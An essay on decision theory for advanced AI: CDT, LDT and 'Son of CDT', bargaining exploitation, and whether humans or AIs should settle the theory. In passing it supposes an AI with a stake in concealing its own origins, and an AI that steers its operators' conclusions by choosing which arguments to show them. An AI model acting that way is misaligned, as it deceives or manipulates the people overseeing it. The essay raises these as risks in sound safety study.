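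In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent takes both boxes, finds the opaque one empty, and leaves with $1,000. The result gives it no reason to think it chose badly, because the opaque box was already empty and taking only that box would have left it with nothing. It may still turn itself into a one-boxer before it meets another predictor, but it will judge that change by its causal effects too.

In their paper on idealized decision theory, Soares and Fallenstein argue that programmers can't delegate decision theory to the system itself. They use the term *optimization target* for the combination of an agent's preferences and its way of working out what would happen if it acted differently. They argue that intelligent agents have reason to get better at hitting this target but, by default, no reason to replace it.

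A bad decision theory also might not hold an AI back enough for anyone to notice. The MIRI agenda describes causal reasoning as unsatisfactory but apparently powerful enough to support systems smarter than people. Such a system could design chips, run companies, and pass every test that didn't involve a copy of itself or a predictor of its choices.

The agenda also warns against delegating a task before understanding what it is. Someone who understands probability theory can ask an AI for faster approximations to ideal Bayesian inference and know what she is asking for. Before anyone understood probability, she could only have asked for "good ways to revise how confident you are about claims", which is much harder to delegate safely. A request for "a good decision theory" may have the same problem today. If an AI took "good" to mean "having the best causal effects if adopted now", Son of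 CDT could be a correct answer.

The contrast with vision applies to ordinary self-improvement, in which an agent changes whatever stops it from getting what it wants. People sometimes give up a standard because of an argument, even though they have lost nothing by that standard. An AI might be able to do the same, but becoming better at poker or physics doesn't guarantee that it would.

### One cent out of ten dollars

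Yudkowsky uses a bargaining game, set out in *Ultimatum Game* (2016), to argue that Son of CDT is a bad place to end up. An experimenter provides $10 for two players to divide, and they play only once. The proposer offers a split. If the responder accepts, each gets the proposed share, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything.

People usually play the ultimatum game fairly. According to *Ultimatum Game*, 85% of proposers offer at least $4, and responders almost always accept $5 but become more likely to refuse as the offer falls. A responder following CDT should accept even $1, because refusing would only cost it the dollar.

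An agent following LDT can refuse low offers because it considers that proposers may predict its policy. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* mentions a policy of refusing a $4 offer with 17% probability. A proposer who tries to keep $6 would then succeed 83% of the time and average $4.98, slightly less than the $5 from an even split. The policy makes unfair offers unprofitable, but the agent still accepts most offers that are only slightly unfair.

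In his 2018 exchange with Michael Cohen, Yudkowsky argued that an LDT agent would be far harsher with a CDT agent. Suppose the CDT agent is the proposer and the LDT agent is the responder. Before the game, the LDT agent works out how the CDT agent would respond to a policy of refusing any offer below $9.99. The CDT agent could offer less and get nothing, or offer $9.99 and keep a cent, so it would offer $9.99. The LDT agent therefore adopts the policy, which gets it $9.99 instead of the $5 it would get from an even split.

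The CDT agent can predict this. It might consider resolving never to offer more than $5, but it predicts that the LDT agent would ignore the resolution and keep refusing. It therefore expects the resolution to cost it a cent and gain it nothing, so it doesn't make the resolution.

It might instead build a tougher successor to play in its place. Here it makes the same calculation, shown in the middle column below.

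| Successor it could build | Its share if the $9.99 demand is fixed | Its share if the demand depends on which successor it would build |
|---|---|---|
| One that gives in | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| One that never offers more than $5 | $0 | $5 |

The CDT agent uses the middle column because nothing it physically does will change what the LDT agent has already worked out, so it builds the successor that gives in. The LDT agent had simulated this reasoning and knew which successor the CDT agent would build, which made the demand worth making. If the reasoning had led to the stubborn successor, the simulation would have shown that demanding $9.99 earns nothing, and the LDT agent would have done better to accept $5. The right-hand column shows this connection between the CDT agent's reasoning and the LDT agent's demand, but the CDT agent doesn't count it as something it controls.

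Yudkowsky concludes that a CDT agent's successors inherit its weakness and keep it even after reflecting. The same reasoning would apply to trades that benefit both sides. If a deal created $10 billion of value and the CDT agent's side got the same 0.1% share, it would receive $10 million. He therefore considers CDT unsuitable for ambitious projects such as coherent extrapolated volition.

The exploitation works only if the LDT agent bases its demand on the ancestor's reasoning and keeps to that demand whatever the successor is like. If the LDT agent looked only at the successor's present code, a CDT agent would recognise that building a stubborn successor would cause the LDT agent to lower its demand, and would build one. Cohen asked whether an AI that could modify itself freely could make itself unexploitable before any rivals arrived. Yudkowsky answered that it couldn't, because the AI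 would expect the LDT agent to ignore the attempt.

### Which agents count as successors

Cohen then asked how the LDT agent would decide which agents to treat this way. "Successor of a CDT agent" can't mean every agent that comes into existence after a CDT agent, because at least one human has already followed CDT, so every future AI would qualify. Defining successors by descent is no clearer. If the programmer of an LDT system had an ancestor who followed CDT, would later LDT agents leave that system with only a cent?

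Yudkowsky replied that Son of CDT is a particular algorithm, as well defined as CDT, that CDT agents would tend to converge on building. Cohen thought it could be almost anything, depending on what adversaries the CDT agent expected. The CDT agent would consider every design it could build before an LDT agent appeared. If LDT agents would treat any of those designs fairly, it would build that one. If they would treat none fairly, they must be mistreating every agent born since the first CDT agent, which seems absurd.

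This dilemma overlooks that an LDT agent could treat two identical machines differently because of where their designs came from, making the harsh demand only of the one that a CDT agent had chosen. No choice of design would then help the CDT agent. But when the machine really is stubborn, an LDT agent following this policy turns down $5 and gets nothing. The policy is worthwhile only if CDT agents expect it and so don't build stubborn machines. Cohen's objection therefore undermines the claim that every LDT agent would find the exploitation worthwhile, but it doesn't show that the exploitation is impossible.

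Linda Linsefors raised the more practical objection that the LDT agent has to know the successor's history. A successor that concealed its origins, or merely left the LDT agent unsure of them, could escape by modifying itself in the right way. Suppose the LDT agent gives probability *h* to the proposer being the kind that gives in, and thinks that any other proposer would offer at most $5. Demanding $9.99 is worth $9.99 × *h*, while settling for $5 is worth $5 for certain, so the demand is the better policy only if *h* is above about 50%.

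A successor could therefore protect itself without a perfect disguise, as long as the other side had no strong evidence about its past. That might work against a stranger, but it would be much harder if the developer had published the original system's design, or if the other side could work out what sort of AI the developer was likely to have built. Concealment would also trouble the developer, because its AI would have a financial interest in keeping its own history secret.

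### Deferring to human judgement

Christiano accepts that reflectively consistent degrees of freedom won't correct themselves, but he doesn't think developers must therefore choose the settings. In the discussion accompanying Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, he says they could instead build a system that defers to human judgement, or to the judgement people would reach on reflection, and adopts whatever settings they would endorse. He finds this significantly more promising than working out the right settings and building a system that has them, partly because developers already need techniques for making an AI defer to people about values, and the same techniques should work for decision theory.

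Deference would weaken the argument about successors. A pure CDT agent builds the successor it expects to have the best effects, whereas an AI that starts with CDT but defers to its developers would build the one they would endorse on reflection. If they would endorse a successor that follows LDT, the AI would build it even if its own causal calculation favoured another. Developers would still have to ensure that the AI wants to defer and continues to want to when it rewrites itself.

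The AI would also have to avoid disaster while still using the wrong theory. Christiano doesn't find the arguments that it would fail especially convincing, particularly for AIs that choose individual actions by whether people would approve of them. He thinks some of the strange failures people have described are ones that more ordinary safety work must rule out anyway, and that others, such as blackmail, don't seem to arise for such systems.

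Yudkowsky replied that this risked "sweeping the same unsolved issues under the rug", because the part of the AI that models human judgement could contain the same flaw. His example was Pascal's mugging, where a tiny probability of an enormous payoff outweighs every ordinary consideration. A programmer who has never heard of the problem might build an AI that adds up everyone's welfare and weights it by probability. It would behave sensibly in training but, once powerful, do something bizarre for a minute chance of a vast reward. An AI trained to predict what people would approve of might learn "add up everyone's welfare" as a compact summary of their judgements, and fail in the same way.

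Something similar could happen with decision theory. The theories agree about most everyday choices, so an AI could learn causal reasoning as a good summary of what people approve of. It could then wrongly assume that people would also approve of causal reasoning in cases involving predictors, and so believe that it was deferring to them by using it there.

Yudkowsky suspected that Christiano was picturing a superintelligence that could predict people almost perfectly, and was assuming that the AI would be *corrigible*, meaning disposed to accept and assist correction. Yudkowsky was thinking of a weaker system that its makers didn't yet trust, whose mistakes might kill people before anyone noticed them. Christiano answered that he wasn't imagining superintelligence, and felt just as good about the approach for existing machine learning systems. That doesn't address the suspicion about corrigibility.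 If people can catch and reverse the AI's mistakes, it can start deferring to human judgement with a rather poor model of it. Such a poor model would be much less acceptable if the AI used it to make an irreversible bargain.

### How much to settle first

The bargaining argument supports the limits Yudkowsky would place on a CDT agent doing a narrow first job. An AI that doesn't think about distant or improbable agents has no reason to give in to them, and one that can't rewrite itself won't become Son of CDT.

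Developers would still have to know which limits to impose, and Yudkowsky thinks they would learn this by studying LDT. He adapts a programmers' maxim that someone who writes the most sophisticated program they can won't be able to debug it, and concludes that developers should understand a theory one step more sophisticated than the one they use. He gives the example of two sorting methods, quicksort and mergesort. He would trust a programmer who understood quicksort but chose mergesort because it was easier to debug, much more than one who chose mergesort because it was the best method they thought they could understand.

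Soares and Fallenstein likewise ask people to solve only part of the problem in advance. People should concentrate on what they need to understand to build a minimal reliable system, and early AI systems could take over some of the research if people had good enough reason to trust their work. This is more realistic than demanding a finished decision theory, which nobody has. A less careful rival could easily overtake a careful developer who insisted on one.

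Rob Bensinger of MIRI gives a different reason for the research. He thinks the strange advice of CDT and EDT points to large gaps in people's understanding of how decision-making works, and that without a better understanding, developers would be working largely blind when they design, inspect and repair their systems. This worries him more than the chance that someone will build CDT into an AI by mistake.

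## The case for making AI good at philosophy first

Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, would prefer that developers build AI systems that reason well about philosophy, including decision theory, and that act on their conclusions. He is not optimistic that people will solve decision theory definitively, and he doesn't want an AI to revise its decision theory by whatever standard it starts with.

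In *On the purposes of decision theory research* (2019), Dai explains why he studies decision theory even though he doesn't expect to settle it. A commenter asked how anyone could trust an AI to rid itself of flaws if nobody could verify that it was free of them. Dai answered that nobody has a formal definition of a decision-theoretic flaw, and that such a definition might itself be flawed. However long researchers search for mistakes, they can't be sure they have found them all. An AI will therefore need to be able to find and fix the mistakes they missed, whichever theory it starts with.

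### Two ways to revise a decision theory

Suppose a CDT agent can rewrite itself on Tuesday and will later play Newcomb's problem twice, against two predictors that are each right 99% of the time. One predictor examined the agent on Monday and has already filled its boxes. The other will examine the agent on Wednesday.

To choose a successor, the agent compares the causal effects of the designs it could build. In the Wednesday game, a successor that takes one box does far better, because the rewrite will affect what the predictor finds. In the Monday game, nothing the agent does on Tuesday can change what is in the boxes, so a successor that takes both gets $1,000 more. The agent therefore builds a successor that takes one box in the Wednesday game and both boxes in the Monday game.

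By the agent's own standard this is the best design, so further calculation won't uncover a mistake. An agent asking which decision theory is *correct* would also ask why it should matter whether a predictor came on Monday or Wednesday, if the two are equally accurate and study the agent in the same way. It might decide that the distinction is arbitrary and give up CDT, or decide that causal influence really is what matters and keep it.

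People can give up a theory because an argument persuades them, and Dai wants an AI to judge candidate theories the same way, by "doing philosophy". He gives the change from CDT to Son of CDT as an example of what he wants to avoid.

He wants AI to be motivated to act on its philosophical conclusions, as well as competent at reaching them. An AI could write a strong essay against causal decision theory and still use it to make decisions. But an AI that acts on its conclusions will also act on the mistaken ones, so a developer who succeeds in motivating it needs its philosophy to be good.

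### What metaphilosophy is

*Metaphilosophy* is the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it good. According to PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, the field's questions include whether philosophers can know anything by thinking alone and how science bears on philosophy.

Dai's interest is more practical. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), he describes philosophy as what people do with questions they have no established method for answering. It seems to work on almost any subject, but it is so slow that people do better to use it to find faster methods. For instance, they used it to work out how to do science instead of using it to settle each scientific question. Decision theory similarly saves people from philosophizing about every choice. Dai would like to find faster methods for philosophy itself, until people understand it at least as well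 as they now understand mathematics or science.

He compares philosophy to a kind of theoretical computer that can edit its output. The computer solves a problem if it eventually stops editing and its last answer is right, but it gives no signal that it has finished, so a reader can't tell whether the current answer will change. One commenter mentions that philosophers accepted for 2,300 years that knowledge is justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier thought of counterexamples.

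Another commenter, replying to Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), complains that the concept is "so hopelessly broad" that people reach it by thinking hard enough about anything. That is a fair complaint about the word, but decision theory raises narrower metaphilosophical questions. One is how much a theory's absurd advice in a very rare case should count against it if it gives good advice in every common case. Two AIs that answered this differently could read the same arguments and adopt different decision theories.

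### Borrowing philosophers or writing down what they do

In *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* (2013), Dai considers three ways the builders of a superintelligent AI could deal with unsolved philosophical problems. They could solve the problems themselves and code in the answers, but then they would have to anticipate every philosophical problem the AI might encounter. The other two approaches leave the answers to be found later.

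In the *black-box* approach, the AI uses the minds of one or more human philosophers as a component, for example by simulating their brains. Its builders don't have to understand how the philosophers reach their answers. Dai puts Christiano's version of indirect normativity in this category. He worries that people can't easily test something they don't understand. Such an AI also seems to need superhuman power before it can run the simulation, so nobody could safely test it beforehand. It's also unclear what would stop it from causing a disaster while it was still philosophically incompetent.

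A commenter suggested developing the brain simulations first. The box would then contain only human beings, whom developers could test in the usual ways, and the AI would only need to care about running a program and following its output. Dai replied that cruder brain-inspired AI would probably arrive before the simulations were accurate enough.

The suggestion has another drawback for decision theory. The commenter would leave nearly all the remaining philosophy to the people in the box, but wanted developers to solve decision theory beforehand, because the AI needs some way to make choices before it can pursue any goal, including protecting the box. The people in the box could improve the AI's decision theory only if the AI let them revise the theory it was using to look after them.

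In the *white-box* approach, developers understand philosophical reasoning well enough to write it down as an algorithm. Dai thinks this may be the most promising approach, because so few people have tried it that there is no strong evidence it's too hard. His earlier post, *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, suggested that easy discoveries might be waiting for the same reason. But he wasn't hopeful, because he saw no progress and no clear hints about how to proceed. More recently, AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* tried to make the terms precise. It begins with a definition of philosophy close to Dai's, "the study of confusing questions", and argues that both human-level and superhuman AIs would be philosophical.

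Developers could also try something in between, and train a model on what philosophers say and write. Dai has doubts about this because a philosopher not only proposes and evaluates arguments, but is also changed by them, which affects how she does both later. He thinks a model might learn to evaluate arguments fairly well, and developers could then search for arguments that it scored highly. But there are few examples of new philosophical ideas to learn from, and training data doesn't record the change that happens inside a philosopher's head. A model that had learned only to evaluate might judge arguments about Newcomb's problem just as today's philosophers do, and keep judging them that way after an argument that would have changed the philosophers' minds.

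Dai wrote this before language models could hold a philosophical conversation. These models now propose arguments as well as judge them, so the first gap looks smaller than it did. It's harder to say whether a model that revises its opinion during a conversation does so for the reasons that would persuade a good philosopher.

### Starting close enough

An AI's philosophical method will presumably have flaws too, so Dai needs a reason to think that these are less dangerous than flaws in its decision theory. His reason involves a *basin of attraction*, which is the set of starting points from which a process ends up in the same place. For example, a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl from any point inside the rim, but not from outside it.

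Dai guesses that the basin around correct philosophical method is bigger than the basin around correct decision theory. He thinks people plausibly start with a philosophical method close enough to the correct one to reach it by self-correction, but clearly don't start with a decision theory that close. For example, a philosopher who trusts her intuitions too much may notice that they change with the wording of a puzzle, and trust them less. Her improved method then helps her find the next mistake. By contrast, a CDT agent that improves itself by CDT's standard becomes Son of CDT, and never reaches the correct theory if that theory is a logical one.

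The evidence for this is thin. Dai offers it as a guess in reply to a comment, and supports it mainly with the contrast between the two starting points. The part about decision theory is stronger, because the CDT agent is a worked example of an agent that starts outside the basin (if CDT is wrong). The obvious evidence for the part about philosophical method is what philosophers have achieved. Updateless decision theory could be an example of progress, since people arrived at it by argument and few would have followed it by instinct, but only if it's closer to the truth than the theories it was meant to replace, which many philosophers would deny. Philosophers might be approaching the truth very slowly, or there might be several basins with different philosophers in each, and nobody can tell which without knowing what the truth is.

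Dai's own later writing gives the argument less support than one might expect. In *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), he lists ways in which humans aren't ready to build extremely powerful technologies: they are bad at philosophy, don't realize how bad they are, and don't understand its nature well enough to know how to improve. His main hope comes from the progress people have "seemingly, mysteriously" made on such flaws over a very long time. He also fears that humanity could get locked into a path that leads to the wrong destination, or stop reflecting too early out of overconfidence. Replying to him, the philosopher Toby Ord was very sympathetic but wasn't sure how to turn "humans are bad at philosophy" into a meaningful statement, and "humans are close enough to correct philosophy" is at least as hard to pin down.

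There may also be no correct method to converge on. One commenter on Dai's work points out that people would then have more reason to work on metaphilosophy themselves, because they would have to decide which ways of thinking they endorse before delegating to anything smarter. Even if humans start inside the right basin, an AI might not. If it has learned some human habits of reasoning and missed others, the human record is weaker evidence about where it will end up.

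### Nothing but philosophy

In 2019 Dai suggested that it would be bad to use superhuman amounts of computation for anything except philosophy, at least until that philosophical work led to a different conclusion. Any decision theory people devise might have a flaw that other agents could exploit, or might make an AI bad at cooperating and negotiating. He thought it better to spend the computation on finding such flaws than on acting on the theory. Under this rule, a system far more capable than people could work on decision theory but couldn't run companies or bargain with other AIs. Less powerful systems could still do ordinary work.

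A developer that followed the rule could not use its best system commercially while its competitors sold theirs. The rule also leaves the AI to judge when it has done enough philosophy, and by Dai's own comparison, there is no signal that the work is finished. Deciding that more thought isn't worth the delay is a philosophical judgement, which the AI could get wrong.

Dai sees a serious risk that an AI would do bad philosophy and get decision theory wrong. He worries more about subtler mistakes than about the AI choosing CDT or Son of CDT. For example, it might simulate another agent for too long, and so give that agent a reason to commit to accepting only deals that favour it. This is one form of what researchers call a commitment race. An AI could make this mistake during its research if it studied bargaining by simulating the agents it expected to bargain with. "Nothing but philosophy"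 would therefore need limits on what the philosophy could involve, and people would have to know some decision theory to set those limits.

### Computing an answer nobody knows how to find

In 2012, Yudkowsky objected to any proposal to have an AI compute the answer to a philosophical question that its makers can't solve. He argued that philosophical problems are hard because people don't know what procedure would give the right answer, not just because they take too much calculation. If people knew the procedure, they could probably find the answer themselves with fairly little computing power. He asked readers to imagine someone claiming to have written a program that would solve the problem of free will in a thousand years of processor time. He didn't think such a program was impossible in principle, but he thought anyone who claimed to know it would work was very probably wrong.

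In *On the purposes of decision theory research*, Dai suggests that working on metaphilosophy may be the easier way to solve decision theory, just as someone who has to factor a large number would do better to look for a factoring algorithm than to start trying factors by hand. That seems reasonable as a claim about effort, but anyone can check a factorization by multiplying, and nobody has a comparable check for a decision theory. In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), Bentham's Bulldog, who is more hopeful about AI philosophers, also considers the lack of verifiable answers the biggest part of the challenge.

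A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* objected, much as Yudkowsky did, that people would already have to know a great deal about a hard philosophical problem, or about a wider class of problems that includes it, to believe that some computation would solve it. The commenter added that automating a task can be much harder than doing it, as with programming a robot to walk.

Dai replied that a class of problems may be easier to understand than a particular problem in it. For example, programmers who gave an AI a good decision theory could have it solve a complicated decision problem that they barely understood themselves. This is a good answer to the claim that people who had the procedure would almost have the answer. He also said that humans already know how to "walk" in philosophy, just very slowly.

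The second reply helps the black-box approach more than the white-box one. People could walk long before anyone could program a robot to do it, and similarly, being able to philosophize doesn't bring them much closer to writing the method down. Developers who ran a simulated philosopher at high speed wouldn't have to write it down, but they still wouldn't know that the philosopher would reach the right answer, which is what Yudkowsky wanted to know. They could only hope that the philosopher had started close enough to correct its own mistakes, which relies on the guess about basins.

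The commenter could imagine philosophers solving metaphilosophy after making a lot of progress on particular problems. They might notice that a few methods, such as translating a problem into a standard form, had produced many of their solutions, and find reasons to trust those methods on new problems. Dai thought their positions were close, though he gave more weight to other routes. If the commenter is right, people who want AI to be good at philosophy should keep working on decision theory. Dai finds it more tractable than most philosophy because a decision theory has to solve many problems at once, which makes progress easier to recognize. He concedes that there has been little clear progress in recent years.

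Dai doesn't expect anyone to solve metaphilosophy before someone builds an AI with general human-level abilities. He says trying has a small chance of a large benefit, and that failure would at least give some evidence of how hard the problem is, which might help persuade people to accept measures as drastic as stopping technological progress. But if people are going to build superintelligent AI anyway, he sees no good alternative to having it do philosophy, because philosophy would otherwise fall disastrously behind everything else the AI speeds up.

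## The case for human-led resolution and a gradual handover

A company that lets an AI reorganise its warehouses can see after a month whether deliveries got faster. If the AI recommends a decision theory, the company has no comparable way to find out whether the advice was good, however careful the AI's philosophical reasoning. People who favour human leadership therefore want humans to keep the final say on decision theory for as long as they reasonably can. AI systems would help with the research, and people would hand over tasks one at a time as they found reason to trust the systems.

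### Who could decide

Suppose an AI system tells its makers that it has found a promising acausal trade. It would irrevocably commit a tenth of everything it ever controls to the goals of agents it will never meet, and it expects agents that reason similarly to do the same for its makers' goals. The makers would give up these resources for nothing if CDT is right, but they might gain more than they give up if EDT or LDT is right.

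The developer's board could choose a decision theory with advice from philosophers. It would need to choose before commercial or military pressure forced a decision, and its advisers would probably disagree with each other. A board in a hurry might adopt the theory of whichever adviser was most persuasive at the time.

A long period of human deliberation would remove the time pressure. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt mentions that people might be happy with a pause of several decades in which humans work on alignment. But every capable developer would have to stop, and Greenblatt expects this to be harder to achieve than a well-managed transfer of authority to AIs. Decades of discussion would also give a mistaken consensus time to become entrenched.

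He also mentions emulated human minds, which are software copies of people's brains. They could do decades of human thinking in a much shorter time, but nobody can make them yet, and somebody would have to choose whose brains to copy. That choice could determine the conclusion, since copies of one convinced causal decision theorist would probably all agree.

The board could also keep its vote and let AI advisers do most of the thinking. Its members would have to understand the advice well enough to reject bad arguments and be open-minded enough to accept good ones that sounded absurd. If they approved whatever the advisers proposed, the advisers would in effect be making the decisions.

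Finally, developers could let the AI decide alone. That would be quick and would avoid the problem of a board that can't follow the argument. But the AI would need a sensible attitude to these questions from the start, and developers' usual tests may not reveal whether it has one.

### Mistakes that nobody can measure

Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about acausal trade and decision-making under deep uncertainty, makes this point with an imaginary conversation between two copies of an AI. The AI is aligned, is as capable as possible at everything that has objective feedback, and has already secured humanity's survival. The copies are wondering what to do about acausal trade.

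The two copies agree to do whatever is best for the values they serve, according to the most reasonable decision theory and probabilities. The first asks how likely it is that distant superintelligences that love pointy shapes make decisions in a similar way. The second answers 0.213. When the first asks why it trusts the principles that produced this number, the second replies that they work, since they have led to accurate forecasts and good results in many settings. The first objects that judging whether something works already relies on principles of this kind. It also asks why, even if the principles have a good record elsewhere, that record should carry over to a question like this one.

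The AI copies consider asking further copies to reflect on the matter, but that is the task the humans already gave them. They decide instead to look up their developers' views from 2030 and idealize them, though one copy asks what idealizing those views would mean.

DiGiovanni calls the ideas that trouble the two copies *wisdom concepts*. A concept is a wisdom concept if people's views about it affect what they would count as a catastrophic mistake, and if nobody can clearly verify that one view is more correct than another. Decision theory meets both conditions. In the trade above, a causal theorist would consider it a catastrophic mistake to accept, an evidential theorist might consider it a catastrophic mistake to refuse, and no experiment would show which was right. DiGiovanni also includes the standards for rational belief and for good philosophy, as well as anthropics, the study of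 what one should infer from the fact that one exists and observes what one does.

Choosing a theory by name would not be enough, because two people who both accept EDT may disagree about what it means to "decide" to cooperate with distant agents who reason as they do. One may mean a general commitment to cooperate with everyone who makes the same commitment, and the other a single helpful act in one situation. DiGiovanni points out that the choice between these meanings affects how much this kind of cooperation should change what an agent does.

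He argues against leaving all of this to AI because some irreversible decisions depend on the decider's attitudes to wisdom concepts, and an AI's attitudes might not end up where people's own would after reflection. The first AIs that people defer to will shape the attitudes of later AIs, and therefore those AIs' decisions. So the first ones need to start with acceptable attitudes.

DiGiovanni grants that an aligned AI may have acceptable attitudes by definition, since it wants what its makers want, but alignment in that sense is an abstract property that nobody can observe directly. Developers can observe that an AI hasn't tried to disempower anyone and does well on tasks with checkable answers. It's an open question how far this predicts that the AI shares its makers' starting attitudes where answers can't be checked. He compares pure deferral to the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage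 out", because an AI that doesn't share those attitudes starts its reflection from flawed ones and may reach flawed conclusions.

DiGiovanni's two copies are willing to change their minds, but they are stuck because every standard they could use to judge a change is itself in question. Yudkowsky worries instead about settings that an AI would choose to keep.

Some evidence suggests that a model's attitudes to decision theory can change without anyone deliberately choosing them. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment in which researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in environments resembling a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. They then gave it 130 questions from DTBench, a benchmark that Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published in 2024. Each answer is scored as agreeing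 with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither. After the training, 24 answers had moved from EDT only to CDT only and two had moved the other way, a net shift of about 32% of the answers that had originally agreed only with EDT.

These are one model's stated opinions, and the training was closely related to the questions, so the result doesn't show that training on ordinary office work would have a similar effect. Still, a developer can't assume that a model's attitude to CDT will stay the same after further training. A company that used simulated negotiations to make its AI a better negotiator might also change, without noticing, the decision theory from which the AI began its reflection.

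DiGiovanni asks which of these questions people need to think about beforehand, perhaps only in outline, and leaves open how much of that work is worth doing. He doesn't conclude that people must settle all of the questions themselves. Many decisions that depend on the answers aren't inherently urgent, so a developer could at least try to postpone them.

### Why human deliberation can go wrong too

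DiGiovanni thinks it might be better to defer to a very large population of copied human minds, who would at least begin with human attitudes. But he gives two reasons why the outcome would still depend heavily on how the process began.

Human-led resolution requires someone to decide which humans to defer to. People can't verify answers in decision theory, so they can't pick the philosophers with the best records. The choice may instead depend on who is influential at the time or whom the developers know. He suggests that careful people who think about the matter early could at least make those in charge aware that they should look for philosophical care when they choose.

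The other is that competition, and anything else that disrupts clear thinking, could distort human philosophy. People, particularly those close to the development of advanced AI, might adopt views for reasons unrelated to their merits. For instance, an executive whose company would profit from an early bargain has a motive to accept the decision theory that favours it. DiGiovanni hopes that setting up a research programme and agreeing on some norms in advance would give people some protection.

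These points weaken the case for human leadership but don't remove it. If the goal is an outcome that people would endorse on reflection, having people do the reflecting seems a natural way to aim at it. But DiGiovanni also asks which kinds of reflection count as progress, and which as manipulation or mere drift. Human leadership doesn't settle that question, because people can drift into a bad theory on their own.

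### An AI that won't act on a disputed theory

In a 2026 LessWrong discussion of why MIRI had given decision theory such priority, one participant argued that decision theory is probably more like values than like beliefs about facts, because there is no reason to expect all sufficiently intelligent beings to reach the same theory. The participant therefore suggested that AI systems could be *decision-theoretically corrigible*. Such systems would try not to take actions that rely on decision theories humans might not endorse on reflection, and they would try to help humans sort out their problems in decision theory.

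This extends a familiar idea about values. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano uses the word broadly. He wants an AI that not only lets people switch it off but also helps him find out whether he built the right AI, correct any mistakes, make better decisions, clarify his preferences, and stay in effective control. An AI that helped him work out what he thought about Newcomb's problem would fit that description well.

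Max Harms goes further in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He thinks the only safe design is an AI that has no views about how the world ought to be, defers entirely to its human operators, and willingly lets them modify it. But even that AI would need a way to choose how to serve them. If its operators told it to negotiate the best price with another company's AI, it would have to decide whether to treat the other AI as a predictor of its behaviour.

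In the counterfactual mugging, an AI that follows Christiano's scheme of scoring actions could give the updateless verdict a probability of only 10% and still hand over the $100. A decision-theoretically corrigible AI would keep the money, because the only theory that recommends paying is one that people may well reject. It would turn down the trade involving a tenth of its resources for the same reason.

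But refusing to pay also relies on a theory. An updateless theorist would say that an AI that keeps the $100 is acting on a mistaken view of rationality, and a causal theorist would say the same if it paid. The rule works in this case only because people are used to treating inaction as the default. Newcomb's problem has no such default, because the player must take either one box or two. The AI should ask its operators if it can. Otherwise, it needs an instruction they gave it beforehand, or it will act on a disputed theory whatever it does.

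This difficulty matters more if such choices are common, and another participant in the discussion reported that decision theory comes up in almost every conversation they have about AI strategy or technical safety. Their example was predicting what many copies of an AI would do when they tried to coordinate. A company might run thousands of copies of one model and want them to share computing time, which would be a large version of the token game. The company could order the copies to share, which would solve the problem for this task but leave the questions in decision theory open.

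The proposal is therefore most useful for large, irreversible acts that can wait, and much less useful for everyday bargaining. Waiting may also have a drawback, since some theories value commitments that an agent makes early. The proposal's author had no opinion on whether the approach was more or less promising for decision theory than for values.

An AI that helps people think can also influence what they conclude. An AI that leaned towards EDT might keep showing its operators cases in which CDT looks foolish and seldom mention the gum case. Even if every argument it gave were sound, its operators could end up with a theory they would not have reached by themselves. People could reduce this risk by asking models with different training for the strongest argument for each theory.

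### Handing over in a hurry

Human leadership takes time, and Greenblatt doubts that developers will have much. He thinks that as AI systems improve, a developer that refuses to defer to them on more and more decisions will become uncompetitive, and that very capable systems will be impossible to control with the methods developers now use on AIs they distrust. He would much prefer more time and calls a rushed transfer hugely risky, but he considers it probably the best available strategy if nobody can secure that time.

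A commentator on his work roughly estimated the time pressure. If a careful company had three months before a reckless rival did something dangerous, and making the situation safe would take 25 to 125 years of ordinary intellectual progress, the company would have to work 100 to 500 times faster than usual. If people insisted on understanding everything their AIs did, checking the work would be about as hard as doing it. Better oversight methods might allow a tenfold speed-up, but probably not a hundredfold one.

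Greenblatt uses "deferring" to mean having AIs do virtually all the work of developing their successors, managing outside dangers, and making strategic decisions. He would still have humans control the long-run decisions that depend on values, such as how to govern Earth and use the resources of space. The AIs would remain corrigible to some group of people or to an institution that people ultimately run. He mostly sets aside the danger that the AIs are secretly scheming against their makers, treating it as a separate problem.

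Greenblatt's main hope is the *Basin of Good Deference*. An AI is in the basin if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to ensure that the AIs it builds are more so, without causing a catastrophe or letting one happen. If the first AIs start inside the basin, they don't have to be perfect, because each generation improves the next. This basin is broader than Dai's, which concerned only philosophical method. It covers everything an AI would need to run the whole process well, including judgement about when to build more powerful systems and when to wait.

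He is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but says it's unclear how it works or how hard it is to get into. If it doesn't exist, people could defer to AIs only on tasks other than making further deference go well, and would have to aim for a different end state.

Staying in the basin takes effort. Greenblatt measures this effort against the work of making AIs more capable and calls the ratio the *deference-goodness tax*. If a developer spends 1,000 units of research effort to reach a new level of capability, and 200 more to make sure that AIs at this level stay in the basin, the tax is 20%. The tax could turn out to be close to zero, or the developer might have to spend ten times as much effort on staying in the basin as on the capability itself. A developer can also reduce the tax by accepting more risk.

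He converts the tax into *lead time*, the time the developer has before outside dangers, such as a rival's AI, overtake it. If the extra work takes three months, the developer needs a three-month lead, unless its AIs can gain time along the way. They might negotiate with rivals, argue for new policies, or publish safety methods that other developers can use.

Greenblatt guesses that, with a good initialization, the AIs would have a more than 90% chance of managing the risks with only a small or moderate lead, perhaps a month, though he puts a question mark after the figure. This is a judgement, and nobody has yet run anything like the process it describes. It also assumes a good initialization. If developers had a 50% chance of achieving one, and always failed without it, a 90% chance of success afterwards would give only a 45% chance overall.

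The estimate is about surviving a dangerous period, and AIs could manage that without reaching a sound decision theory. Greenblatt would first defer to AIs that are qualitatively no more capable than the best human experts, though he thinks they might run more than 30 times as fast as people. At 30 times human speed, each AI would do about two and a half years of thinking in a month. That's a short time for a question that has divided philosophers for 57 years, even with many copies working on it. Most of the copies would presumably be busy with more urgent problems.

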